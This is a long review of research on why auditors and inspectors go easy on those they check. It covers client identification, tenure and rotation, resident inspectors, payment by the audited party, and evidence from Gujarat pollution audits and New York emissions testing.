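The word "impossible" is too strong for this evidence. In the experiment on auditors, both groups rejected the company's accounting in most cases, and their approval rates differed by eight percentage points. That difference could matter a great deal in borderline cases, but it falls well short of showing that auditors approve whatever the client wants.

King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, challenged the conclusion with 44 pairs of university students. In each pair, one student played a manager who chose how much money to steal from an imaginary investor, and the other played an auditor who guessed the amount. A low guess made the audit cheaper but less likely to catch the theft. If the audit missed the theft, the auditor might have to pay damages.

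In some pairs, the managers could send messages about how much they intended to steal, and the auditors could see what the managers had taken in the first five rounds. Managers could use the messages and this record to build a false reputation for honesty. The auditors became more trusting, and the managers stole more.

King then strengthened the bonds among the auditors. They worked through the instructions together and learned that the others would be told who had the highest damages. These auditors did not become too trusting when managers sent messages. King concluded that loyalty to a group of auditors could cancel the bias, and recommended that audit firms build strong teams.

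Each of the four versions of the experiment had only 11 pairs. The treatment also combined group feeling with the threat of embarrassment, and the threat alone might have made the auditors more careful. But the experiment shows that the bias can disappear without any change in the financial incentives, a possibility Bazerman and colleagues did not allow for.

Another possible safeguard is to have auditors form their own view before they see the client's. This would extend the finding that people were less biased when they read the documents before taking a side. *The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism*, a dissertation on how auditors review the previous year's work, gives this idea some support. It reports that forming explicit expectations first led to more disagreement with earlier judgments, whereas group affiliation had no significant effect.

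Moore and colleagues found evidence against the idea that auditors are less biased if they work out their own figures before seeing the company's. Half of the auditors in their study did this, and it did not significantly change their approval rates or the effect of who had hired them. But all of the auditors knew whose side they were on when they began to read. An audit firm could test a stronger version of the idea by giving a disputed item to a colleague without revealing what the client wants.

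### Professional identity as a counterweight

If group loyalty can bias auditors, loyalty to their own profession might protect them. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, tested this in two experiments with auditors who had no history with the client. Auditors who shared more of the client's values agreed more with its preferred accounting. When Bauer reminded auditors of their professional identity, that difference disappeared and they became more sceptical.

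Bamber and Iyer found that auditors who identified more strongly with the profession acquiesced less. Svanberg and Öhman's Swedish survey seems to contradict this. It found no link between how strongly auditors identified with the profession and how often they acquiesced or cut corners, which Svanberg and Öhman considered ominous given the earlier finding.

However, the strength of an auditor's professional identity differs from its salience, which is how much the auditor has it in mind at the time. An auditor may care deeply about the profession but not think about it during an afternoon with the founder. Bauer's earlier thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, supports this distinction. Auditors with stronger professional identities did not agree less with the client, even after a reminder of that identity. But the reminder removed the difference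 in agreement between auditors who identified strongly with the client and those who identified weakly.

The studies also tested different effects of professional identity. The Swedish survey looked at whether it makes all auditors less likely to acquiesce, whereas Bauer found that a reminder of it weakened the effect of identifying with the client. The Swedish result is evidence against the first effect but doesn't rule out the second.

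| Source | Participants | Feature examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Iyer | 252 auditors | Strength of professional identification | Linked to less acquiescence |
| Svanberg and Öhman | 141 Swedish auditors | Strength of professional identification | No link to acquiescence or careless work |
| Veltrop and de Haan | Dutch financial supervisors | Strength of professional identity | Weakened the harm from identifying with the industry |
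| Bauer, thesis | Experienced auditors | Strength of professional identity | No reduction in agreement with the client |
| Bauer, article | Auditors | Reminder of professional identity | Removed the effect of identifying with the client |

Results are split on how strongly identification with a client affects judgment. The results on reminders are encouraging, but they come only from Bauer's experiments, which measured single judgments on a written case. An audit can last for weeks, and a reminder may wear off within days. Bauer also measured whether auditors agreed with the client, not whether the client was right, so more scepticism could produce more false alarms.

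Identification may do more harm when a reasonable auditor could decide either way than when the evidence and rules are clear. A second experiment in Bauer's thesis used a case with a clear answer and could not establish whether identification made any difference.

Öhman and Svanberg found that auditors identified more with clients they had served longer, and suggested rotation as a remedy. In Bauer's study, however, auditors favoured a client they had never dealt with because they shared its values. A new auditor can therefore identify with a client from the first day.

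## Repeated visits, personal ties and resident inspectors

An auditor who returns to the same client learns things about it that training doesn't cover. By the third visit, she knows which warehouse holds the unsold stock and which of last year's explanations were false. But she also knows the managers and has signed two reports approving their accounts, so if she finds an old error, she has to admit that she missed it.

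Time with a client can therefore make an audit more or less accurate. An auditor who knows the client is better able to look in the right places and recognise what she sees. But loyalty may make her report less of what she finds, and habit may lead her to skip places that have always been in order. The probabilities below are invented, again for a site with ten real violations.

| Year with the client | Looks | Recognises | Reports | Expected number recorded, out of ten |
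|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 5.8 |
| Tenth | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 4.1 |

The auditor records about four violations in both the first year and the tenth, but the remedy in the first year is a better handover from her predecessor, while in the tenth it is a different auditor.

Counting violations by year can't separate the effect of an auditor's knowledge from that of closeness to the client, but other comparisons can. Some auditors have a personal tie to a client before they first audit it, so the effect of the tie can't come from what they learned on earlier visits. Others return after a colleague made the previous visit, which interrupts the relationship but leaves them most of their knowledge. Researchers can also check an audit against an event that the auditor doesn't record, such as a product recall or a bankruptcy. The factory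 auditors in Short and colleagues' study recorded 4% fewer violations when they returned to a factory, but that figure alone can't show whether they missed any.

### Recalls after repeat inspections

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested whether the results of FDA inspections at medical device plants predict later recalls, and whether it matters that the investigator has been to the plant before. Their data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2000 to 2006. About a third of the inspections were repeat visits, and in 73% of those the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection.

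In simplified form, the model was:

log(recall hazard) = baseline + b₁ × inspection result + b₂ × visits by this investigator + b₃ × (result × visits) + controls

The recall hazard is the rate at which a plant has recalls at a given time after an inspection. The controls include the plant's recent recalls, the number and type of its products, and the company that owns it. The b₃ term allows the relationship between an inspection result and the recall hazard to change as the same investigator returns to the plant.

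About 45% of inspections led to no action, 39% to voluntary correction by the plant, and 16% to official action, the most serious result. Good results predicted fewer recalls. In one version of the model, the recall hazard was about 27% lower after an inspection that led to no action than after one that led to official action. But each further visit by the same investigator removed about half of that difference, so a clean result from an investigator who had visited often gave little information about the plant.

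The hazard itself also rose with repeat visits, whatever the result of the inspection:

| Visit | Change in recall hazard |
|---|---|
| Investigator's second visit to the plant, compared with the first | 21% higher |
| Investigator's third visit, compared with the first | 57% higher |
| Each further visit directly after the investigator's own previous one | About 22% higher |
| Each return after another investigator's visit | About 40% lower |

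The last two rows are converted from the coefficients of a separate model in the online appendix by Ball and colleagues. They are the most useful for separating the effect of knowledge from that of closeness. In both cases the investigator knows the plant from earlier visits, but the hazard rises only when no other investigator has visited in the meantime. If knowledge of the plant were harmful in itself, the hazard should have risen in both cases. The 40% fall when another investigator has visited is based on only 423 visits, and that investigator's work may account for part of it.

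Ball and colleagues found little sign that the FDA sent the same investigators back to plants it was already worried about. Neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection result predicted how often the same investigator returned, and the rise in hazard was just as large among routine inspections alone. The same investigators returned more often to plants with the riskiest kind of device, but the model controls for the kind of device. The model compares plants within the same company rather than each plant with itself over time, so an unmeasured difference between plants could still explain some of the result.

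The estimate hardly changed when the researchers gave each investigator a separate baseline, so the effect also did not come from a few lax investigators who made many return visits.

Returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to reach the most serious result, which gives little support to the idea that they went easier on people they knew. That estimate is imprecise, with a range from about 18% lower odds to 27% higher, and it doesn't cover smaller violations. Enno Siemsen, one of the researchers, offered another explanation to the trade magazine Today's Medical Developments: a plant whose managers know the investigator may relax its standards. The managers would know what the investigator checks and could neglect other things. The investigator would then be failing to find problems more than failing to report them, and this could happen without any loyalty to the plant.

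Ball prefers recalls to violation counts because recalls are hard to manipulate. But they are an imperfect measure, since manufacturers start most recalls themselves and a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling. This would distort the result only if companies became more careful as the same investigator kept returning, which seems unlikely.

The researchers proposed rotating investigators or scheduling them so that someone else makes a visit between one investigator's visits. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, estimated that rotation could cut recalls by 100 a year, or 20%. This estimate holds only if repeat visits cause the whole increase in recalls. Changing the sequence is better supported than banning returns, because investigators who returned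 after a break did well.

### Auditors and executives from the same university

Investigators who return to a plant gain both knowledge and familiarity, whereas auditors and executives who attended the same university have a tie before the first audit. In *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) collected the educational histories of auditors and executives in China by hand. They compared audits by connected auditors, who had attended the same university as the client's executives, with other audits.

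Connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the client was in financial distress. That alone could be a sign of better auditing. *Guanxi and Auditing*, an account of this research from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, discusses how social ties can both improve and impair audits. An executive might tell a fellow graduate things they would not tell a stranger, and the auditor might learn that a company in trouble had found a lender.

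Companies with connected auditors were more likely to restate their profits downwards later, meaning the first figures had been too high. This makes it less likely that school ties mainly gave auditors better information, which should have led to fewer corrections. These companies also reported higher discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will pay their debts, rather than on cash received or paid.

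Share prices also responded less to profits that connected auditors had approved, which suggests that investors trusted those profits less. Guan and colleagues also found that connected auditors earned higher fees. This makes the result harder to interpret, because clients may have been paying for leniency, and friendship may only have helped the two sides agree to it. A company that wants an easy audit may also look for an auditor its finance director knows. Donghui Wu, one of the researchers, says that social ties can help auditors and executives collude and can also bias auditors unconsciously.

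The measure probably counts many pairs as connected who were never friends, since two people can attend a large university ten years apart and never meet. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. But the result comes only from China, which *Guanxi and Auditing* describes as having weak law enforcement and an economy in which personal connections matter a great deal, so a shared university may matter less elsewhere.

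### Mistakes in the first years

Most studies of how long audit firms keep their clients have found more audit failures near the start of the relationship than later. Regulators, however, have worried about long relationships for decades. In 1976 a US Senate report warned that an accounting firm might come to identify so closely with a client's managers that it could no longer act independently, and mentioned requiring companies to change firms as one remedy.

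Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan published one of the best-known studies of auditor tenure in 2002. Deloitte's *Inquiry into Auditor Independence* (2002), a letter to an Australian parliamentary committee, included the study's text as an attachment. Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms, had an interest in the result because it keeps its clients longer if the law doesn't require rotation, but the study itself appeared in an academic journal.

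If an auditor has substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year, the auditor must say so in the report. Geiger and Raghunandan took 117 American companies that showed signs of financial distress and went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998, and checked whether the last audit report before bankruptcy contained this warning. Only 59 did. The model was:

log(odds of a warning) = constant + b₁ × log(years with the client) + b₂ × size + b₃ × financial stress + b₄ × default on debts + b₅ × days from report to bankruptcy

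Audit firms that had served the company longer were more likely to have given the warning (p = 0.029). Serving for more than three years made a clear difference, with no detectable further gain beyond six.

New auditors might miss the signs because they don't yet understand the business, or they might see the signs and keep quiet. Audit firms often charge less than their costs in the first year to win a client, and recover the loss later. A firm that loses the client in the second year never recovers the loss, so a new auditor has a financial reason to please managers it hardly knows. Geiger and Raghunandan acknowledge that their data fit both explanations.

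They looked only at companies that failed, so they could not count false alarms. If long-serving auditors simply gave more warnings to everybody, they would look better in this sample without being more accurate. The early weakness also seems to depend on the audit firm's size. *Auditor tenure and going concern opinions for bankrupt clients* repeated the test on 401 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2008. It found no link between length of service and missed warnings at the four largest firms, but smaller firms still missed more warnings in their first years with a client.

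Singer and Zhang point out a problem with all such studies. Companies with poor accounts quarrel with their auditors and replace them more often, so bad accounts can cause short relationships instead of the other way round. Singer and Zhang avoided this problem by studying misstatements that had already begun. They measured how long the audit firm had served the company when an error first entered the accounts, then counted the annual reports issued before somebody corrected it. How long the error lasted could not affect the length of service, because they had measured that service when the error began.

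Long relationships look worse by this method. Errors lasted about 9% less time under fairly new audit firms, and about 6% longer under long-serving ones, than under firms that had served for a medium period. Each additional year of service prolonged an error by about 2% during the first ten years and had no further effect after that.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 provided a second test, because its clients had to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were accurate. Singer and Zhang compared former Andersen clients whose misstatements had begun in 2000 or 2001 with similar companies that kept their auditor. The former Andersen clients corrected their errors sooner. But after Andersen's disgrace, the firms that took over its clients had a special reason to check the old accounts, so an ordinary change of auditor might help less.

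Both sets of findings could be right because the tasks differ. An auditor has to understand a company's prospects to warn that it may fail, and that takes time. But when an error has been in the accounts for three years, the existing auditor has already approved it, perhaps more than once, whereas a new auditor has no earlier approval to defend. Singer and Zhang studied only companies that eventually corrected their accounts, so their result doesn't cover errors that both old and new auditors missed.

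### Replacing the person or the firm

Rotation rules may require the audit firm to replace the partner, the senior accountant in charge of the audit, or require the client to hire a different firm. A new partner has no friendships at the client but inherits the old partner's files, most of the team and an employer that wants to keep the contract. A new firm inherits none of these and has to learn about the client almost from the beginning.

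American law requires the partner to leave after five years and stay away for another five. The European Union decided that this was not enough, reasoning that a new partner would still be under pressure to keep a long-standing client. Since 2016 it has required listed companies and certain others to change audit firms, normally after ten years, although member states can allow extensions. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), tried to introduce a similar rule, but Congress blocked it in 2013.

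Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used the regulator's confidential data on more than 3,300 American companies between 2008 and 2014, including 3,852 changes of partner and 431 changes of audit firm. They compared each client with itself over time and found that audit quality neither fell over a partner's five years nor clearly improved when a new partner arrived. The main exception was that companies announced corrected accounts more often in the two years after a change.

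The sample was large enough to detect even small effects, so this is evidence that five years with one partner does little harm in the United States, but it doesn't show that ten years would be harmless. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the five-year limit may be short enough to prevent a decline. Audit firms also try to smooth the change of partner. New partners work more hours in their first year, and at large clients they often shadow the departing partner beforehand.

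Changing the audit firm had larger effects, both good and bad. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, which suggests that they noticed problems their predecessors had accepted. The regulator's inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firms' own work, which Gipper and colleagues attribute to unfamiliarity with the client. They found a similar but weaker pattern when a lead partner and another senior member of the team changed together. Companies often change auditors because something has gone wrong, so some of these effects may come from the companies' troubles.

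Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied audit adjustments in China, a measure closer to the auditor's own decisions. An audit adjustment is the difference between a company's draft and published figures when the auditor finds an error and makes the company correct it. The study used 6,341 yearly observations of companies from 2006 to 2010, according to a summary by CUHK Business School. Partners were more likely to require an adjustment in the last year before they had to leave.

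A departing partner knows the client as well as ever and has never had a longer relationship with it, but a colleague is about to read the files. The researchers conclude that partners correct the accounts before handing them over. If so, partners had been letting some errors pass in earlier years, or had not looked hard enough for them. The study also found more adjustments in the new partner's first year, so rotation seems to help both because the old partner fears embarrassment and because the new partner takes a fresh look.

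These benefits depend on the successor being a real check. CUHK Business School has pointed to close ties between departing and incoming auditors in China, which may weaken the rotation rule. Partners in China can also return after only two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that they were more likely to return to clients whose interim auditors had just required larger adjustments. Those clients may have found the replacement strict and wanted their former auditor back. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) describes partners who leave before they reach the limit and return later. Their temporary replacements did no better work, so these changes satisfy the rule without providing a fresh look.

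Audit firms can keep knowledge of a client while changing the people by replacing them one at a time. *Staggered Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality* compared audits in which two partners sign the report. When firms replaced the two partners in different years, auditors required more adjustments and clients later restated their accounts less often than when both partners left together. Firms that plan their rotations carefully may also be better in other ways, but the result held when compulsory rotation determined the timing.

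### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

Some inspectors work inside the organisation all year, as embedded evaluators at AI companies now do. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs resident inspectors and gives them offices at nuclear power plants. They can walk into the control room on an ordinary day, follow a repair from start to finish and hear what the operators say when no inspection is under way. An occasional visitor sees none of this, but resident inspectors also see the same plant staff every day for years.

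The NRC has tried to preserve the knowledge inspectors gain at a plant while limiting their attachment to it. Its 2005 rules limited every resident inspector to seven years at one plant and required managers to observe inspectors' work on site. NRC instructions from 2019 repeated the seven-year limit for residents at fuel-cycle plants, which process nuclear fuel, and allowed short extensions so that inspectors would not have to move in winter. The current general policy, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, dates from March 2025 and makes managers responsible for keeping inspectors objective.

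The NRC's 2026 instructions for fuel-cycle plants require resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, as a way to refresh their judgment without transferring them. An inspector who has got used to a leaking valve at one plant may see that another plant would have fixed it. The instructions also ask for inspections at night, at weekends and during shutdowns. They provide for a handover of about three months between the old resident and the new one, which should reduce the new resident's first-year mistakes.

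Limiting how long resident inspectors can stay at a site has drawbacks. In 1997 the commission asked its staff to weigh objectivity against continuity of expertise when they decided how long inspectors should stay. The staff's paper that year reported that residents had less experience on average than in the past, and that the rate of departures from the programme had risen in each of the previous four years. Its figures don't establish that the limit caused people to leave, but requiring inspectors and their families to move is unlikely to help a regulator keep experienced staff.

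A transfer can also waste an inspector's technical knowledge. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, by a former instructor at the NRC's training centre, describes a recruit with 30 years' experience of pressurised water reactors whom the agency assigned to boiling water reactors, the other main American type. The NRC sent another recruit, who had just done very well on the course for boiling water reactors, to a plant with a pressurised water reactor. In a survey the article cites, 19% of respondents felt that the agency did not properly consider expertise and background when assigning residents.

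The seven-year limit is a judgment about how to weigh an inspector's knowledge of a plant against the risk of identifying with its management. The NRC could test the limit by sending a second team to repeat some inspections, then comparing what residents miss in their first year at a plant with what they miss in their seventh. Without such a comparison, the limit is a reasonable precaution, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

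### Examiners inside large banks

The Federal Reserve also stations teams of examiners at the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia Business School and a former banker. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) relied largely on interviews with people inside the New York Fed.

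Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors. Decisions needed so much agreement that colleagues softened criticism before it reached anyone who could act on it. Some interviewees described capture, meaning that supervisors had come to serve the banks' interests, and one said it had set in within three weeks. Long friendships can't form that quickly, which suggests that new examiners were adopting the habits of the team they joined. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire people who would challenge the consensus, and that it encourage them to speak up.

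Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience of bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and *This American Life* published parts of them in September 2014.

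In one recording, examiners discuss a legal deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that their senior supervisor found dubious. They raised it with Goldman rather gently, and afterwards one of them worried that pressing harder might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. Examiners do depend on banks for information, but their access loses much of its value if they avoid hard questions to protect it.

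The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. Dudley defended his examiners before a Senate subcommittee that November and said their role was more like a fire warden's than a police officer's. A federal judge had already dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in April 2014 because the law she relied on did not protect her complaint, so the judge did not have to decide whether she had been right about Goldman.

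Beim's interviews and Segarra's recordings show how deference can work in a meeting, details that data on recalls or restatements don't capture. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or what causes it. Beim spoke to people who already knew that supervision had failed, and hindsight makes earlier caution look like weakness. Segarra chose what to record, and journalists chose what to broadcast. Neither source compares examiners stationed at a bank with those who only visited, or an examiner's early years with later ones. Timid managers could have produced the same behaviour even in examiners who felt no attachment to the bank. Ball and colleagues had data on hundreds of investigators and could compare consecutive visits with interrupted ones, so their result is a better basis for deciding how to assign inspectors.

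## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike the New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs, many third-party auditors depend for their pay on the organisation they audit, which also picks them and can replace them. In Short and colleagues' factory study, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, but nobody knew how many violations the factories had.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat compared pollution auditors' measurements with independent ones. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much inaccuracy poor skill or attachment to the client could still explain once the auditor's incentives change.

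### How plants bought pollution audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring the more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules already covered competence and rotation. Each audit team needed four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

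Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory tests at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. The experiment covered the audit years 2009 and 2010 and all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for the new system, which had four parts:

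- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not dismiss that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
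- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors.

The researchers calculated each auditor's accuracy score as follows:

error for one pollutant = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

score = (average error for water pollutants + average error for air pollutants) ÷ 2

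A score of zero was best, and a negative score meant that the auditor reported less pollution than the back-checks found. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this formula, so it was better at detecting consistent bias than careless work.

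Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

### Readings just under the limit

The table compares auditors' readings with back-checks from the end of the second year. Particulates are the soot and dust in chimney smoke.

| Share of readings | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
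|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False passes (the difference) | 29% | 5% |
| Particulates: just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The share of false passes is net of any readings that auditors wrongly reported as over the limit.

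Unlike the auditors' readings, the back-checks did not cluster just under the limit. They would have if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants spending only as much on filters as they needed to pass, or the regulator setting a limit that most plants could barely meet. At plants that hired their own auditors, 59% of the back-checks for particulates were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings.

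Back-checks also found pollution far below the limit at some plants that auditors had reported as just under it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a passing number was cheaper than taking a sample. If so, the auditors made some clean plants look dirtier than they were.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-check would happen, so some may have run their filters only for the auditor. This could account for part of the 29%, but not for the difference between the two systems, because plants in both groups knew their audit dates. Missing reports could also have skewed the results, since roughly 30% of the plants filed none in a given year. When the researchers reweighted the results to represent all the plants, the new system still cut false passes by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 before reweighting.

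### The same firms under both systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the results differed only because the new system attracted better auditors. When they compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit under the new system. Across all firms, the difference was 15 points.

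A firm that didn't know how to sample smoke would have got it wrong under both systems, so the firm's skill can't explain why its reports differed between them. Its general outlook, such as a belief that most plants are honest, can't explain the difference either.

This finding has two limitations. A firm could employ several teams, and may have sent its best one to the plants where it expected back-checks. The 18-point figure also comes only from the auditors' reports. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with back-checks, the difference between the systems was smaller than the estimate for all firms and not statistically significant (p = 0.12), partly because far fewer readings had a matching back-check.

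The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from money and how much from attachment to the client. Random assignment took away the plant's power to reward a lenient auditor, but it also replaced auditors who may have known the managers with auditors who probably didn't. Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately.

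Other evidence from Gujarat suggests that money mattered a great deal. Unconscious bias can distort how an auditor interprets a reading, but it doesn't explain well why an auditor would report a reading without taking one. When auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to plants outside it. Auditors were already randomly assigned to clients by then, so weaker ties to clients are unlikely to explain the rise. But the bonus began for everyone in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused it.

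About four-fifths of the false passes disappeared without any new training, so poor skill explains at most about one-fifth. Some of that fifth was probably still deliberate, since auditors continued to report too many particulate readings just under the limit. This proportion applies to a routine measurement by people with relevant degrees. PwC's auditors in Seoul, by contrast, did not recognise benzene, and a bonus for accuracy would not have helped them identify it. The audits in Gujarat were also so bad before the reform that a similar reform elsewhere might achieve less.

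### Cleaner plants and a new rule

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

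The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. An accurate report therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk than the others. The average reduction also depends on a few plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

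In 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong. It is unclear whether the reform has lasted, and only new back-checks could show whether the reports stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people who did the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

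### Garages that test their own customers' cars

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price, which was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study below. Garages can't lower the price to attract drivers, but they can make the test easier to pass. Most also repair cars, which gives them a reason to do this. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs.

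Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The researchers then examined whether pass rates were higher where drivers had more garages to choose from. In simplified form, the model was:

probability of passing = constant + b × competitors within 0.2 miles + mileage + age, make and model of car + area + year

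| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor |
|---|---|
| All tests | 0.09 percentage points higher |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | 0.25 points higher |
| Cars from 2001 or later | No clear change |
| Garages in their first year of testing | 0.29 points higher |
| Luxury cars | No clear change |

On average 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor turned about one failure in a hundred into a pass.

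The difference between older and newer cars is good evidence of cheating. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase these beforehand, but the computer then shows that some of its checks are incomplete. New York accepted two incomplete checks in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in later models, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars. If garages in busy areas were only making better repairs, the newer cars should have passed more often too.

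Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch garages, which may be why competition didn't help their cars pass.

This effect probably comes from the fear of losing business, since a nearby competitor doesn't change an inspector's skill or affection for a customer. The pressure seems to act on the garage more than on the individual inspector, because most inspectors earned an hourly wage, and Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research in which inspectors who changed jobs adopted their new employer's pass rate. Nobody retested the cars, so the study can't show how many passes were false in total.

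*Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, also found signs of manipulation near a limit. Immediately after a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed.

The effect of side business may depend on what the business is and how the owner runs it. In *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, Pierce and Toffel (2013) analysed millions of emissions tests and found that some combinations of services and some forms of management made testers stricter. They argue that customer loyalty, reputation and the threat of government sanctions affect different kinds of testers differently. A ban on all side business could therefore exclude some of the stricter testers.

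Governments could also remove the driver's choice of tester. *A Case for Smog-Check Monopolies* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies vehicle inspections in Chile and concludes that each local market should have a single tester, which would permanently reduce emissions without making the service worse. Companies could still compete for the right to run each local monopoly. As with random assignment in Gujarat, a tester would gain no customers by being lenient.

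### Auditors of carbon offsets

Companies make up for their own emissions by buying carbon offsets, which pay for reductions elsewhere, such as by protecting a forest. The developer of an offset project earns credits to sell, and chooses and pays the auditor who checks how much the project reduces emissions.

Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argued that audits of carbon offsets can't guarantee that the credits are genuine. Cynthia Giles is a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In a longer report, they examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to have seriously overstated their benefits. All were registered with Verra, the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits. Of the 33 auditors that had Verra's approval at the time, 21 (64%) had worked on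 at least one of these projects.

Giles and Coglianese blamed the auditors' financial incentives and unconscious bias towards their clients. Both can easily influence audits of offsets, which depend on judgment. For example, an auditor of a forest project has to judge how many trees would have been lost without the project, which can't be measured.

Verra and the auditors' trade association, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), objected. REDD-Monitor published Giles and Coglianese's replies in *Caveat emptor*. The website is critical of offsetting, so it is not a neutral source on the dispute.

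The IAVVB accused Giles and Coglianese of selecting bad projects. The two replied that they had done so openly, to find out whether a few bad auditors had approved most of those projects. Their result shows that the problem was widespread, but not that payment by developers caused it. Unlike in Gujarat, the study had no comparison group of auditors whom somebody else had chosen and paid. An auditor that checks many projects could also have approved one bad project through an honest mistake.

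The IAVVB also argued that auditors only check whether a project follows the registry's rules, and that the registry is responsible for the credits. If this is right, a skilled and independent auditor would still approve an overstated project when the rules are too generous. Verra said it was introducing better methods for calculating credits. Giles and Coglianese accepted that these might help, but replied that developers would still choose and pay their own auditors.

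Verra would be a poor choice to assign the auditors, because its fees rise with the number of credits, so auditors would depend on an organisation that gains from generous audits. Even if auditors were assigned at random, an offset market would need the assignment to be run by a body as disinterested as the regulator in Gujarat, which earned nothing from a favourable report.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

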